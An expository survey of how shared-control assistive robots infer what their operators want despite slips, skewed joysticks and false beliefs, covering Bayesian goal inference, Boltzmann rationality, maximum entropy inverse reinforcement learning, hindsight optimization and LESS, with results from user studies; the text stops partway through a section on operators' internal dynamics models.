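# Human error and inconsistency in learning what people want from shared-control robots

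## Shared control and the sources of human error

In shared control, also called shared autonomy in many papers, a person's commands and a robot's own actions jointly steer one machine. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, semi-autonomous cars and powered wheelchairs, and much of the research concerns robot arms that help people with paralysis or muscle weakness eat, drink and open doors. The person giving the commands is the operator, and what the operator is trying to achieve is the intent. In most of these systems, the robot has to infer the intent from the commands, which are often clumsy, mistaken or inconsistent.

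### Seven joints and a two-axis joystick

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical case, in which an operator uses a joystick to get a bite of tofu with a seven-jointed robot arm. The joystick tilts forward and back or left and right, so it can command only two kinds of motion at a time. The usual solution is to have the operator switch between modes. A horizontal mode slides the fork sideways, forward and back, a vertical mode raises and turns it, and a tilt mode tilts it. If nothing goes wrong, the operator lines up the fork in the horizontal mode, angles it for the cut in the tilt mode, pushes it down in the vertical mode, levels it in the tilt mode, and returns to the vertical mode to stab the tofu.

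People who need an assistive robot arm often can't operate complex controls. In *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath (2022) notes that the more severe a person's impairment, the fewer interfaces that person can use. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes interviews and observations in people's homes, where most participants could control only one or two input axes. Shared control is a compromise for these participants, because a fully autonomous arm would spare them the steering, but they worried about autonomous robots failing and wanted to stay in control at all times.

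One definition of shared control, which Gopinath takes from a survey by Abbink and colleagues, requires that either the human or the robot could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. Gopinath objects that this often fails for assistive arms, because the operator could not do the task alone. This also matters for inferring intent, because if an operator has never been able to do the task well unaided, the robot has no clean recording of how that person acts on their intent when unimpeded.

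There are several ways to divide the work. The operator can pick a destination and leave the driving to the robot, or the two can take turns. In the arrangement that Losey and colleagues used, both act at every moment and the controller blends them:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$$

Here $a_h$ is the arm motion that the operator's command calls for, $a_r$ is the motion the robot would choose, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (operator alone) to 1 (robot alone). The rule that sets $\alpha$ is called the arbitration. The robot's motion is a sum of motions toward each candidate goal, weighted by how likely that goal seems. At the start of a meal, when every morsel is equally likely, this sum pulls the fork toward the middle of the morsels, where there may be no food.

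The robot's help is only as good as its guess about the operator's intent, and a joystick gives it little information to guess from. Gopinath illustrates this with a gripper and two objects. Movement along one axis fits both objects equally well, but a short move along the other axis shows which one the operator wants. An operator in the control mode for the first axis can therefore steer flawlessly without revealing the target.

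Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people steer a seven-joint arm with one joystick in two modes. They compared their camera-based system with an assistance method that needs a list of possible targets in advance. When that list was wrong or incomplete, the method's bad guesses frustrated the operators and got in their way.

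### The decision model

Researchers usually describe the operator's task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state, $s$, is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the tofu. An action is anything the chooser can do in that state, which for the operator is a joystick command, $u$. The reward function, which the robot does not know, gives states and actions numerical scores that represent the operator's preferences. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state.

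The Q-value ties these together. It is the total future reward expected from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, R(s_{t+k},u_{t+k}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; u_t = u,\; \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A command can have the highest Q-value, and so be the best one available, even if it has no visible effect. For example, a mode switch doesn't move the arm or earn an immediate reward, but it can have the highest Q-value because it allows later commands to move the arm to the tofu.

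The robot keeps a probability for each candidate goal $g$, and the set of these probabilities is its belief, $b$. After each command it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \;\propto\; P(u_t \mid s_t, g)\; b_t(g)$$

The robot multiplies each goal's old probability by how likely the observed command would be if the operator had that goal, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the candidates are tofu, rice and water, each starting at one third, and the operator pushes left. If an operator who wants tofu would push left 60% of the time here, one who wants rice 30% and one who wants water 10%, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. A second push to the left, with the same likelihoods, changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Psychologists use the same arithmetic to model people watching other people. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), the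 modeled observers start with a weight for each goal and multiply it by the likelihood of every new action. That model assumes that the person being observed knows the surroundings perfectly, which is a strong assumption for somebody steering a seven-joint arm.

All the psychology sits in the likelihood, $P(u \mid s, g)$. This is the human model, the robot's assumption about how an operator with a given intent chooses actions. The simplest human model is perfect rationality. Write $Q^{*}_g(s,u)$ for the Q-value when the goal is $g$ and every later command is the best possible one. Then

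$$P(u \mid s, g) = \begin{cases} 1/n & \text{if } u \text{ is one of the } n \text{ commands with the highest } Q^{*}_g(s,u)\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The zero probability causes the trouble. Suppose the best command is left for tofu, forward for rice and right for water. The operator wants tofu, but their hand slips and pushes the joystick right. The probabilities of tofu and rice drop to zero, and later pushes to the left can't raise the probability of tofu, because zero times anything is zero. The next push left reduces the probability of water to zero too, so every goal now has zero probability in the robot's calculations.

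### Why operators depart from the best command

To be perfectly rational, an operator would need not only a steady hand but also to know how the machine responds to every command, foresee the consequences through to the end of the task, weigh risks in proportion and want the same thing throughout. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon criticized a similar ideal in economic theory, which assumed that people had all the information and found the best option. Simon argued that real people have neither the information nor the computing power for that, so they look for an option that is good enough and stop there. He called this bounded rationality, meaning sensible choice within limits of knowledge, foresight, time or computation. He compared it to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. For an operator, the joystick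 is much of that environment.

A shaking hand is the most obvious source of error. An operator with tremor holds the joystick toward the tofu, but every few readings the stick swings far enough to point at the rice. Dunlop and MacKenzie (2026), in *Modelling and Correcting the Effects of Tremor on Touchscreen Interaction*, isolated the effect of shaking by inducing it in 24 people without a tremor condition. Electrical pulses shook the hand holding the phone while participants tapped targets with the other. Misses rose from 3.9% with no stimulation to 19.2% at the strongest setting, and each tap took about 22% longer. These percentages come from phone use and won't carry over to a robot arm.

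Remotely operated eye surgery more closely resembles shared control. According to *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), the pinch of 13 participants varied three times as much when they used an input device as when they moved the instrument by hand. Finger tremor rose in 10 of the 13, though with one trial per condition the rise could be chance. The device scales hand movements down, which should steady the tip of the instrument but does not steady the hand giving the commands.

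Even an operator with good motor control can give misleading commands when the interface has too few inputs. To move up and to the left, toward a cup on a shelf, the operator may have to go left first and then up, and halfway through, the commands look exactly like those of someone reaching for a bowl beneath the shelf. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), eleven non-disabled people did kitchen tasks with a seven-joint arm and a three-axis joystick, once with the standard modes and once with a mapping in which the arm travels wherever the gripper points. With the new mapping, average completion time fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds, mode switches from 11.1 to 7.4 and pauses from 52.7 to 31.2. Since the people and the tasks were the same, roughly a third of the switches and two fifths of the pauses had come from the old mapping, and a robot that read them as signs of what the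 operator wanted would have mistaken effects of the controls for the operator's intentions.

Operators also hold wrong beliefs about how the machine responds. Wang and colleagues point out that, with standard controls, the same joystick push can rotate the gripper quite differently once the gripper has turned by 90 degrees. An operator who expects the earlier response will push firmly and steadily in the wrong direction, even though the push is the right choice given that belief. Some of the ten people with motor impairments in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023) had difficulty estimating how far the arm would move at their speed setting. The researchers observed this but did not measure it, so it shows that the problem occurs in the target population but is little evidence of how often.

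An operator's wrong belief about the controls and a slip in using them can produce the same signal. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied this with a sip-and-puff device, a straw that recognises hard and soft sips and puffs. If the robot registers a hard puff, the operator may have wrongly thought that a hard puff was the right command, or may have meant a soft puff and blown too hard. Gopinath and colleagues told these errors apart in ten people by using two tests that are not part of ordinary robot use. They showed each person a picture of a robot action and asked which breath would produce it, and they separately named a breath and asked the person to perform it.

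Short foresight is harder to identify. The typical example is an operator who drives the gripper straight at a mug, arrives facing the wrong side of the handle, and has to back out and turn. Someone planning further ahead would have turned first. A robot that assumes the operator has unlimited foresight will infer from the direct approach that the operator wants something the gripper can grasp at its current angle.

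An experiment by Wang and colleagues bears on this indirectly. Participants had to bring the gripper through a small goalpost at a particular angle. This took an average of 33.56 seconds with the standard modes, where operators must work out in advance how turns and travel will combine, and 12.45 seconds with the new mapping, where steering does both. Some of the difference is time spent switching modes, so the experiment can't show how far ahead participants were planning.

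Laboratory work on reaching examines a related limit, the time available for thought. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* treats the choice of where to aim as a decision made under limited reaction time, and separates the noise in that choice from the noise in the movement that follows. An observer sees only where the hand ends up, which combines both kinds of noise, and a robot reading a joystick likewise receives only the combined result.

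Attitudes to risk matter when some outcomes are much worse than others. An operator carrying a full glass past a laptop may swing wide, and a robot whose model assumes the shortest path could mistake the detour for a trip to another goal. Evidence on simple movements suggests that such caution isn't excessive. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* describes experiments by Trommershäuser and colleagues in which people pointed rapidly at a touchscreen showing a reward circle that partly overlapped a penalty circle. They shifted their aim away from the penalty by close to the best possible amount, which means that they had an accurate sense of their own variability. The wide swing may likewise be right for someone whose hand shakes, but the robot could recognise this only if it had information about the shaking. The experiments don't address whether people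 judge as well with an unfamiliar seven-joint arm as with their own finger.

Operators also make fewer errors with practice. On the first day an operator presses left, sees the arm swing the wrong way, and presses right, but after a few weeks this stops happening. *Modeling inter-trial variability of pointing movements during visuomotor adaptation* reports, citing research by Cohen and Sternad, that movements become more variable early in skill training. Some of that variability may be exploration that helps people learn. If so, a beginner using shared control sometimes pushes the stick just to see what happens, and the robot can't infer the goal from such a push. Inexperience also limits many user studies. Wang and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial and one practice trial for each control system, so inexperience probably caused at least some of those 52.7 pauses.

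Finally, what people want may change between occasions. Someone who usually eats the rice first may want water first today, or smaller bites, or less help. The evidence for this is thinner than for the other causes. Gopinath let people with and without spinal cord injuries adjust the robot's assistance by telling the experimenter what to change. The settings they chose gave neither the fastest completion nor the fewest mode switches. He concludes that people are optimising something more complicated than time or effort. This shows that a robot's reward function can easily be wrong, but not that preferences change from day to day.

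### Random error, systematic error and inconsistency

When a robot infers what its operator wants, the cause of an error often matters less than its pattern. Random errors have no consistent direction, while systematic errors recur in the same direction. Inconsistency over time means the operator's behaviour changes between occasions, so a model of the operator that fitted last week no longer fits.

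Random and systematic errors need different treatment, as a simple example with two equally likely goals shows. The robot is programmed to assume that each command has a 70% chance of pointing toward the true goal. If the operator's slips are random and 12 of 20 commands point the right way, the eight wrong commands cancel eight of the right ones. Each of the remaining four multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives about 30 to 1 in favour of the correct goal. If the operator is instead biased, so that 12 of the 20 commands point toward the wrong goal, the same arithmetic gives about 30 to 1 in favour of that goal. More data makes this worse, and after 100 commands in the same proportions the odds in favour of the wrong goal exceed 20 million to 1.

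Such biases have physical as well as mental causes. Thompson, Loke and Argall (2022), in *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation*, worked with stroke survivors and people with spinal cord injuries, some of whom could not push a joystick into every part of its range. An operator who can't push the stick fully to the right will always send weak or skewed commands toward objects on that side. The researchers mapped the region each person could reach and stretched it to cover the joystick's full range. In the six people whose data they analysed, this showed promise in widening the range of available commands, especially for those who started with the smallest range.

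A correction like that works only as long as the operator's abilities stay the same. Thompson and colleagues themselves note that the effects of an impairment shift from day to day. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* raises the same problem for wheelchair drivers, whose joystick settings need readjusting as their abilities change. Dunlop and MacKenzie cite a four-week study by Montague and colleagues in which people with motor impairments played Sudoku on a touchscreen, and the same person's abilities differed significantly between sessions. Fatigue, stress and caffeine make tremor worse even in people without disease, as *Empirical classification of fatigue-induced physiological tremor in robot-assisted manipulation tasks* points out. These changes in ability are much better documented than changes in preference, and a robot that receives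 only joystick input has trouble telling the two apart.

Researchers disagree about which kind of error a robot most needs to handle and how to handle it. Some treat errors as noise, so the robot need only expect better commands more often than worse ones, and the slips average out over repeated commands. Others hold that errors follow from the operator's limits and often make sense once the robot takes those limits into account. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) developed this view for false beliefs about how a machine responds. A third approach has the robot learn the errors from data. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues report that this approach is highly accurate with enough data but struggles with intents absent from the training set. The robot can also rely less on its inference, whatever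 the human model. Belsare and colleagues' arm gave its own motion more weight only as its confidence rose, and never more than 80%.

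## Treating human error as random noise

The smallest change that rescues the perfectly rational model is to allow mistakes and make bad ones rarer than mild ones. Researchers call the result noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a command grows exponentially with its Q-value:

$$P(u \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,u)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,u')\big)}$$

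The sum in the denominator runs over all available commands and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the operator picks better commands. At β = 0 every command is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the formula approaches the perfectly rational model.

Suppose the best command in some state has a Q-value of 0, a slightly misaimed one has −0.5, and a push in the opposite direction has −4. With β = 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 62%, 37% and 1%. Under this model, small steering errors are common and gross errors are rare. That describes an unsteady hand better than a fixed error rate, which makes every wrong command equally likely.

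β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the Q-values. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β values can't be compared between systems that score commands differently.

### One slip and one skewed joystick

Two cups, A and B, stand on a table, and the robot starts with a probability of one half that the operator wants each. The operator wants B. At every step the operator can push toward either cup, and a push toward the wrong one has a Q-value 2 lower than a push toward the right one. The operator's hand slips, and the first command goes toward A.

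A robot that assumes the operator is perfectly rational now gives B a probability of zero, and no later command can raise it. A robot that assumes β = 1 expects an operator who wants B to push toward A about 12% of the time, because $e^{-2}/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.12$, and an operator who wants A to do so 88% of the time. The slip leaves B at 12%. Each push toward B then multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so one push cancels the slip and three bring B to 98%.

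With β = 0.1, both the slip and the correct commands have little effect. The slip lowers B only to 45%, and three correct commands raise it only to 60%.

In this example, any β above zero eventually leads the robot to the right cup, as long as more than half of the commands point that way. The robot can get there without identifying whether tremor, distraction or a clumsy interface caused the slips. This is a large part of the model's appeal, because a joystick signal rarely reveals the cause.

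The choice of β still matters, because a shared-control robot has to start helping before it has all the evidence. If β is too high, one slip sends the arm toward the wrong cup, and if it is too low, the operator has steered most of the way before any help arrives. The calculation also treats each command as a separate piece of evidence. If the robot reads the joystick 20 times a second, a single half-second slip counts as ten wrong commands. At β = 1, those ten commands put the odds at nearly 500 million to one in favour of the wrong cup.

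Now suppose that the operator's hand is steady but the joystick is skewed, so that 6 of every 10 commands go toward A, the wrong cup. After 10 commands, the four toward B cancel four of the six toward A, and the remaining two are enough for a robot with β = 1 to be 98% sure that the operator wants A. A robot with β = 0.1 is only 60% sure after 10 commands, but it reaches 98% after 100 commands in the same proportions. Lowering β delays the wrong conclusion but does not prevent it, because the model cannot represent errors that favour one side.

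### Where the exponential comes from

The formula began as a theory of choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup over salad three times out of four, adding a sandwich to the menu may draw choices away from both, but soup should still beat salad by three to one. It follows that each option $o$ has some positive value $v(o)$, and that people choose it in proportion to its share of the total:

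$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}$$

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the steps from Luce's rule to robotics. If the value is an exponential function of the reward, $v(o) = e^{R(o)}$, the result is the Luce–Shepard rule. If the options are also trajectories, meaning complete sequences of movements, the result is the Boltzmann model that roboticists use. Luce's rule does not itself require the exponential, and the best reason for using it comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from recorded behaviour.

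Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same recordings, including one that gives every action a reward of zero and so makes all behaviour equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a principled way to choose among them. They modelled drivers' routes from data they described as inherently noisy and imperfect.

Their method describes each trajectory τ by a list of features, $\phi_k(\tau)$, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle. It looks for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the recorded averages, $\hat\phi_k$. Many distributions would do that, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads out:

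$$\max_P \; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi_k(\tau) = \hat\phi_k, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

Attaching a multiplier $w_k$ to each feature constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log P(\tau) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(\tau) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(\tau)\Big)$$

The weighted sum is the reward of the trajectory, so this is noisy rationality applied to whole trajectories. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) treats the two models as equivalent. There is no separate β because the size of the weights already reflects how consistently drivers take the best route, with larger weights for more consistent drivers.

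This derivation is the strongest argument for treating errors as noise. Any other distribution with the same averages would be less evenly spread, and so would assume some regularity in people's behaviour that those averages do not establish. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) explains that Ziebart and his co-authors reached the exponential form by minimising the worst-case predictive loss. If a robot knows only the averages, no other forecast has a smaller worst-case loss across the distributions that fit them.

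Both results are mathematical proofs that take the recorded averages as given. If the recordings come from someone whose joystick drifts to the left, the method matches the drift, and the weights come out as if the person liked being on the left.

The original derivation also assumes that actions have predictable results. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the 2008 model relied on a heuristic argument for cases where chance affects what happens next. Without a correction, such a model can treat a lucky outcome as something the person chose. Ziebart and colleagues published a version for these cases, maximum causal entropy, in 2010. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) recounts its history.

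The method remains standard. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as the approach to use when no single reward function explains the behaviour clearly better than the rest. Its most useful application for shared control was already in the 2008 paper, where Ziebart and colleagues inferred drivers' destinations from the first part of their routes. Inferring the target of a robot arm's reach from the first few seconds of movement is the same task.

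### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani and colleagues turned this way of inferring destinations into a complete shared-control method. Earlier systems usually predicted the single most likely goal and helped only with that one, so the operator got no help while the goals were still hard to tell apart. The new method helps with all the goals at once, in proportion to how likely each is. It uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

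The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and has a cost function for each one. In the experiments, the cost was fixed for every moment spent far from the target and lower within a short distance of it. Under a given goal, commands that reduce the remaining cost of reaching it are exponentially more likely. The robot updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each joystick command.

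The robot counts only the operator's commands as evidence of the intended goal, not the arm's actual motion. Otherwise it would steer toward the cup it already rated most likely, then take the arm's progress toward that cup as further evidence that the operator wants it.

The robot then has to choose its own action. Javdani and colleagues model this choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The robot can see the arm's position but not the goal. The model penalizes the robot for not yet having reached the goal, and for the squared difference between its action and the motion that the operator's command would have produced unaided. The second penalty discourages the robot from overruling the operator.

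An exact solution would have to consider every command that the operator might give later and how each would change the belief, which is far too much to compute. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after its next action. The expected cost of an action $a$ is then a weighted average over goals:

$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u)$$

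In this formula $x$ is the arm's position, $u$ is the operator's command, $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then acting as well as possible for goal $g$. Suppose two cups are ahead of the gripper, one to the left and one to the right, each with a probability of one half. Moving forward brings the gripper closer to both, so the robot starts forward at once. Moving left helps with one cup as much as it hurts with the other, so the operator's command decides the sideways motion.

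To calculate $Q_g$, the robot also assumes that the operator will stop steering and leave it to finish alone. This assumption is false, but it means that a wrong human model can distort the robot's belief about the goal but not its estimate of the cost of reaching each one.

The drawback of hindsight optimization is that the robot never acts to gather information. Gopinath's gripper could reveal which of two objects the operator wanted by moving a short way along the right axis. Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot will know the operator's goal a moment later, so it gives the robot no reason to make that move. Javdani and colleagues accept this because operators give commands continuously anyway and would probably dislike a robot that worked against them to learn more.

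Ten people with robotics experience who had never used the system tested hindsight optimization. Each person used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, picking up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with a conventional system that predicted one goal and blended in its own motion. Half started with each system. Hindsight optimization led to faster grasps (p = 0.006) and less joystick input (p = 0.021).

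On average, the participants preferred blending to hindsight optimization. Asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.90 and hindsight optimization 4.10. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant with ten people, but both were the opposite of what the researchers had expected, since earlier studies had found that people would give up some control for speed.

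The joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's motion. One participant got faster with practice but still disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes the same trade-off in later work on assistive robots, where more autonomy reliably improved success and efficiency but weakened people's sense of control.

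Both systems in the experiment inferred the goal with the same noisy-rational model and differed in how they used its output, so the results can't show whether that model is better than another. The comparison between the two systems is also imperfect, because the blending system based its confidence on distance and gave no help from the starting position, while hindsight optimization helped from the start. Some of the time saved may have come from helping earlier.

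### Fitting β to the operator

Jain and Argall (2018) tested the inference itself in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*. For a given goal, their robot scores a command by the angle between the direction the operator pushes and the direction the robot's own planner would move. They use this angle in place of the Q-value in the noisy-rational formula. They call β a rationality index, and expected it to account for the effects of awkward interfaces, impairments, obstacles and distractions. They set it to 0.045, the value that gave the best predictions on data from a pilot experiment.

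The effect of that β depends on the angle's units. If the angle is in degrees, a β of 0.045 makes a perfectly aimed command about 3,300 times as likely as one in the opposite direction. In radians, the same β makes the perfectly aimed command only 15% more likely.

Jain and Argall added two safeguards that the basic formula lacks. They averaged the observations over two seconds, which reduces the problem of one slip being counted many times. They also assumed a 10% chance at each step that the operator had switched to another goal. With two cups, B therefore always has a probability of at least 10% before the next command arrives, however many commands have gone toward A, and a few pushes toward B can raise it again. The skewed joystick still does harm, because the robot favours whichever cup most of the recent commands point to, but the error no longer builds up without limit.

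Twelve non-disabled people who had never operated a robot arm steered a six-jointed one with a three-axis joystick, retrieving objects, pouring and placing. In some trials they switched goals partway through. Four inference methods ran at the same time on the same commands:

| Method | Evidence it used | Allowed for a change of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesic | Current distance to each goal | No memory of earlier positions |
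| Memory-based | Path so far, with costly paths exponentially less likely | No |
| RBII-1 | Distance to each goal, accumulated over time | Yes |
| RBII-2 | Distance plus noisy-rational commands | Yes |

The amnesic method identified the correct goal far less often than the others (p < 0.001). The memory-based method made the largest share of correct predictions when people kept to one goal, and RBII-2 did when they switched, but these differences were not significant. When people changed their minds, RBII-2 did significantly better than the memory-based method on a measure that penalises a robot for being confidently wrong (p < 0.01).

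This does not show that modelling commands as noisy choices made the difference, because the memory-based method is also a noise model, based on maximum entropy. Its main disadvantage was that it had to treat a change of mind as one long mistake. The comparison between RBII-1 and RBII-2 better isolates the effect of the commands, since both methods allowed for a change of goal.

The participants then repeated the tasks with assistance. The robot gave no help until the probabilities of its two most likely goals differed by more than 30 percentage points, and its share of control never exceeded 70%. In the two-cup example, a robot with β = 1 would start helping towards the wrong cup after a single slip. A robot with β = 0.1 would still give no help after the slip and three correct commands.

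People were significantly faster with both RBII methods than when steering unaided (p < 0.001), and faster with RBII-2 than with RBII-1 (p < 0.05). They also switched modes less often with both methods, and the two did not differ significantly. But everyone steered unaided first, then with RBII-1, and then with RBII-2. People improve quickly with an unfamiliar arm, so practice could explain some of the gain and perhaps all of RBII-2's small advantage. The order does not bias the comparison of predictions, because all four methods used the same commands.

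In another part of the study, the same twelve people watched recordings of the arm moving and said which object it was heading for. RBII-2 was right more often than they were. They said "not sure" more often, and they saw only the arm, while RBII-2 also had the joystick commands.

Using one β for everyone is crude when some operators have steadier hands than others. *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) reports a larger study in which the robot fitted β to each person from a training task. The participants were 24 people without motor impairments and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used the three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device.

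Predictions were significantly better with a person's own β than with values fitted to other participants (p < 0.001). The fitted values were also higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users. Jain takes this to mean that joystick users could give more rational commands. But a β fitted to commands measures the person and the interface together. The difference could equally come from the sip-and-puff device, which forces its users to move the arm along one axis at a time, even when the best path is diagonal.

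For participants with impairments, inferring goals was sometimes harder with the joystick than with sip-and-puff, even though the joystick conveys more information. Jain suggests that tremor and limited hand movement made their joystick signals noisier. In trials where these participants used the joystick and kept to one goal, adding the noisy-rational commands did not improve inference over distance alone. These results suggest a possible problem for the arms' intended users, but only three participants with impairments used each device.

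Participants in both groups rated RBII-2 better than RBII-1 at inferring their goals, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so fitting one extra number seems to help. But that number doesn't capture which way a person errs, so the robot treats an operator whose commands always veer left the same as one whose commands scatter. Other researchers have the robot re-estimate β during use or give each kind of feedback its own β, and separate studies have measured how much a wrong model hurts performance.

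### When options are nearly identical

Luce's rule has a weakness that doesn't depend on how reliable the operator is. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good. The noisy-rational model gives each path a probability of 1/2. If there is also a second path on the right, a centimetre from the first and just as good, the model gives each of the three paths a probability of 1/3. The probability of going right therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the right side is no more attractive than before.

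The economist Gerard Debreu raised this difficulty in 1960. It matters more for robots than for menus, because an arm moves through continuous space, where every path has countless near-copies. A path through a narrow gap, or one that takes a joint close to its limit, has fewer of them than a path through open space.

Bobu and colleagues show how this distorts what a robot learns. When someone demonstrates a path that has many similar alternatives, the model divides the probability among all of them, so the demonstrated path looks improbable under every reward function that would favour it. The robot therefore learns too little from such paths and too much from paths with few similar alternatives. How much it learns from a demonstration depends partly on the shape of the workspace, which has nothing to do with what the person wants.

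Their remedy, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides the weight of each trajectory ξ by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

$$p(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar\xi)\, d\bar\xi}$$

The function $s$ is large when two trajectories have similar features and shrinks as their features diverge. In the obstacle example, the left path has no near-copies, so its crowding is 1. Each path on the right has a crowding of 2, for itself and its near-copy. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the left path keeps its probability of one half.

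Bobu and colleagues checked this against human choices in a web study with 80 people, three of whom they excluded for inattention. One group chose between a left path and a right path around an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. From the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left and LESS predicted 47.5%, while 41% actually did.

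People's choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction. The observed figure lies between the two predictions, and with 37 people, the lack of a significant difference from LESS is weak evidence that LESS is right. The study gives good reason to doubt the standard Boltzmann model, but its participants made deliberate choices from a picture and did not have to steer anything.

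Bobu and colleagues then used simulations to test whether a better model of choice leads to better inference. They generated demonstrations from simulated people who followed either the Boltzmann model or LESS, and had a robot infer the reward function with each model. Each model did better on the demonstrations it had generated. LESS therefore helps to the extent that real people choose as it predicts, and the web study is the main evidence that they do.

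Finally, twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand while it carried a coffee mug, keeping it low over the table, away from a laptop or away from themselves. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the researchers measured consistency instead of accuracy. A robot can't evaluate every possible path, so it uses a random sample, and its conclusions should not depend on which sample it draws.

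On the laptop task, LESS produced more consistent inferences than the Boltzmann model from a single demonstration with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no detectable difference with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task, but not on the task of keeping the mug away from the person. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suggest that a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its inferences, which would make them consistent but not necessarily correct.

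LESS corrects how the model counts options, but it still treats errors as noise. The two-cup example has only one command toward each cup, so there are no near-copies to discount. With the skewed joystick, LESS therefore gives the same answer as the standard formula and assigns 98% probability to the wrong cup.

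## Explaining errors by false beliefs and imperfect controls

A robot can cope with a skewed joystick if its model of the operator includes the skew. A command that looks like a mistake is often a sensible choice for someone who misunderstands the controls, or a good choice that the operator failed to carry out by hand or breath. If the robot can learn how a particular operator's commands go wrong, it can correct for the error instead of relying on it to average out.

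Suppose an operator believes that pushing the joystick left always moves the gripper left, but in the current mode it moves the gripper down. A robot using the noisy-rational model would treat each push as evidence that the operator wants something lower down. A robot that accounted for the false belief would instead treat the pushes as evidence that the operator wants something on the left, and could move the gripper there.

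### Recovering what the operator expects

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine developed a way to find an operator's beliefs about what each command will make the machine do. They call these beliefs an internal dynamics model. As an example of how the beliefs can be wrong, they cite a 1981 psychology study in which people predicting the path of a moving object tended to ignore or underestimate inertia.

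The method starts with commands recorded on tasks whose goals are known to the robot, such as steering to a marked target. From these commands alone, the robot has to infer how the operator expected the machine to respond. The usual way to learn a machine's dynamics, recording which state follows each action, doesn't work here because it captures what the machine did and not what the operator thought it would do.

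To do this, Reddy and colleagues keep the noisy-rational formula but calculate the Q-values in the world as the operator imagines it. For task $i$, with known reward $R_i$, the Q-value of command $u$ in state $s$ satisfies

$$Q_i(s,u) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi(\cdot \mid s,u)}\big[R_i(s,u,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_{u'} \exp Q_i(s,u')$$

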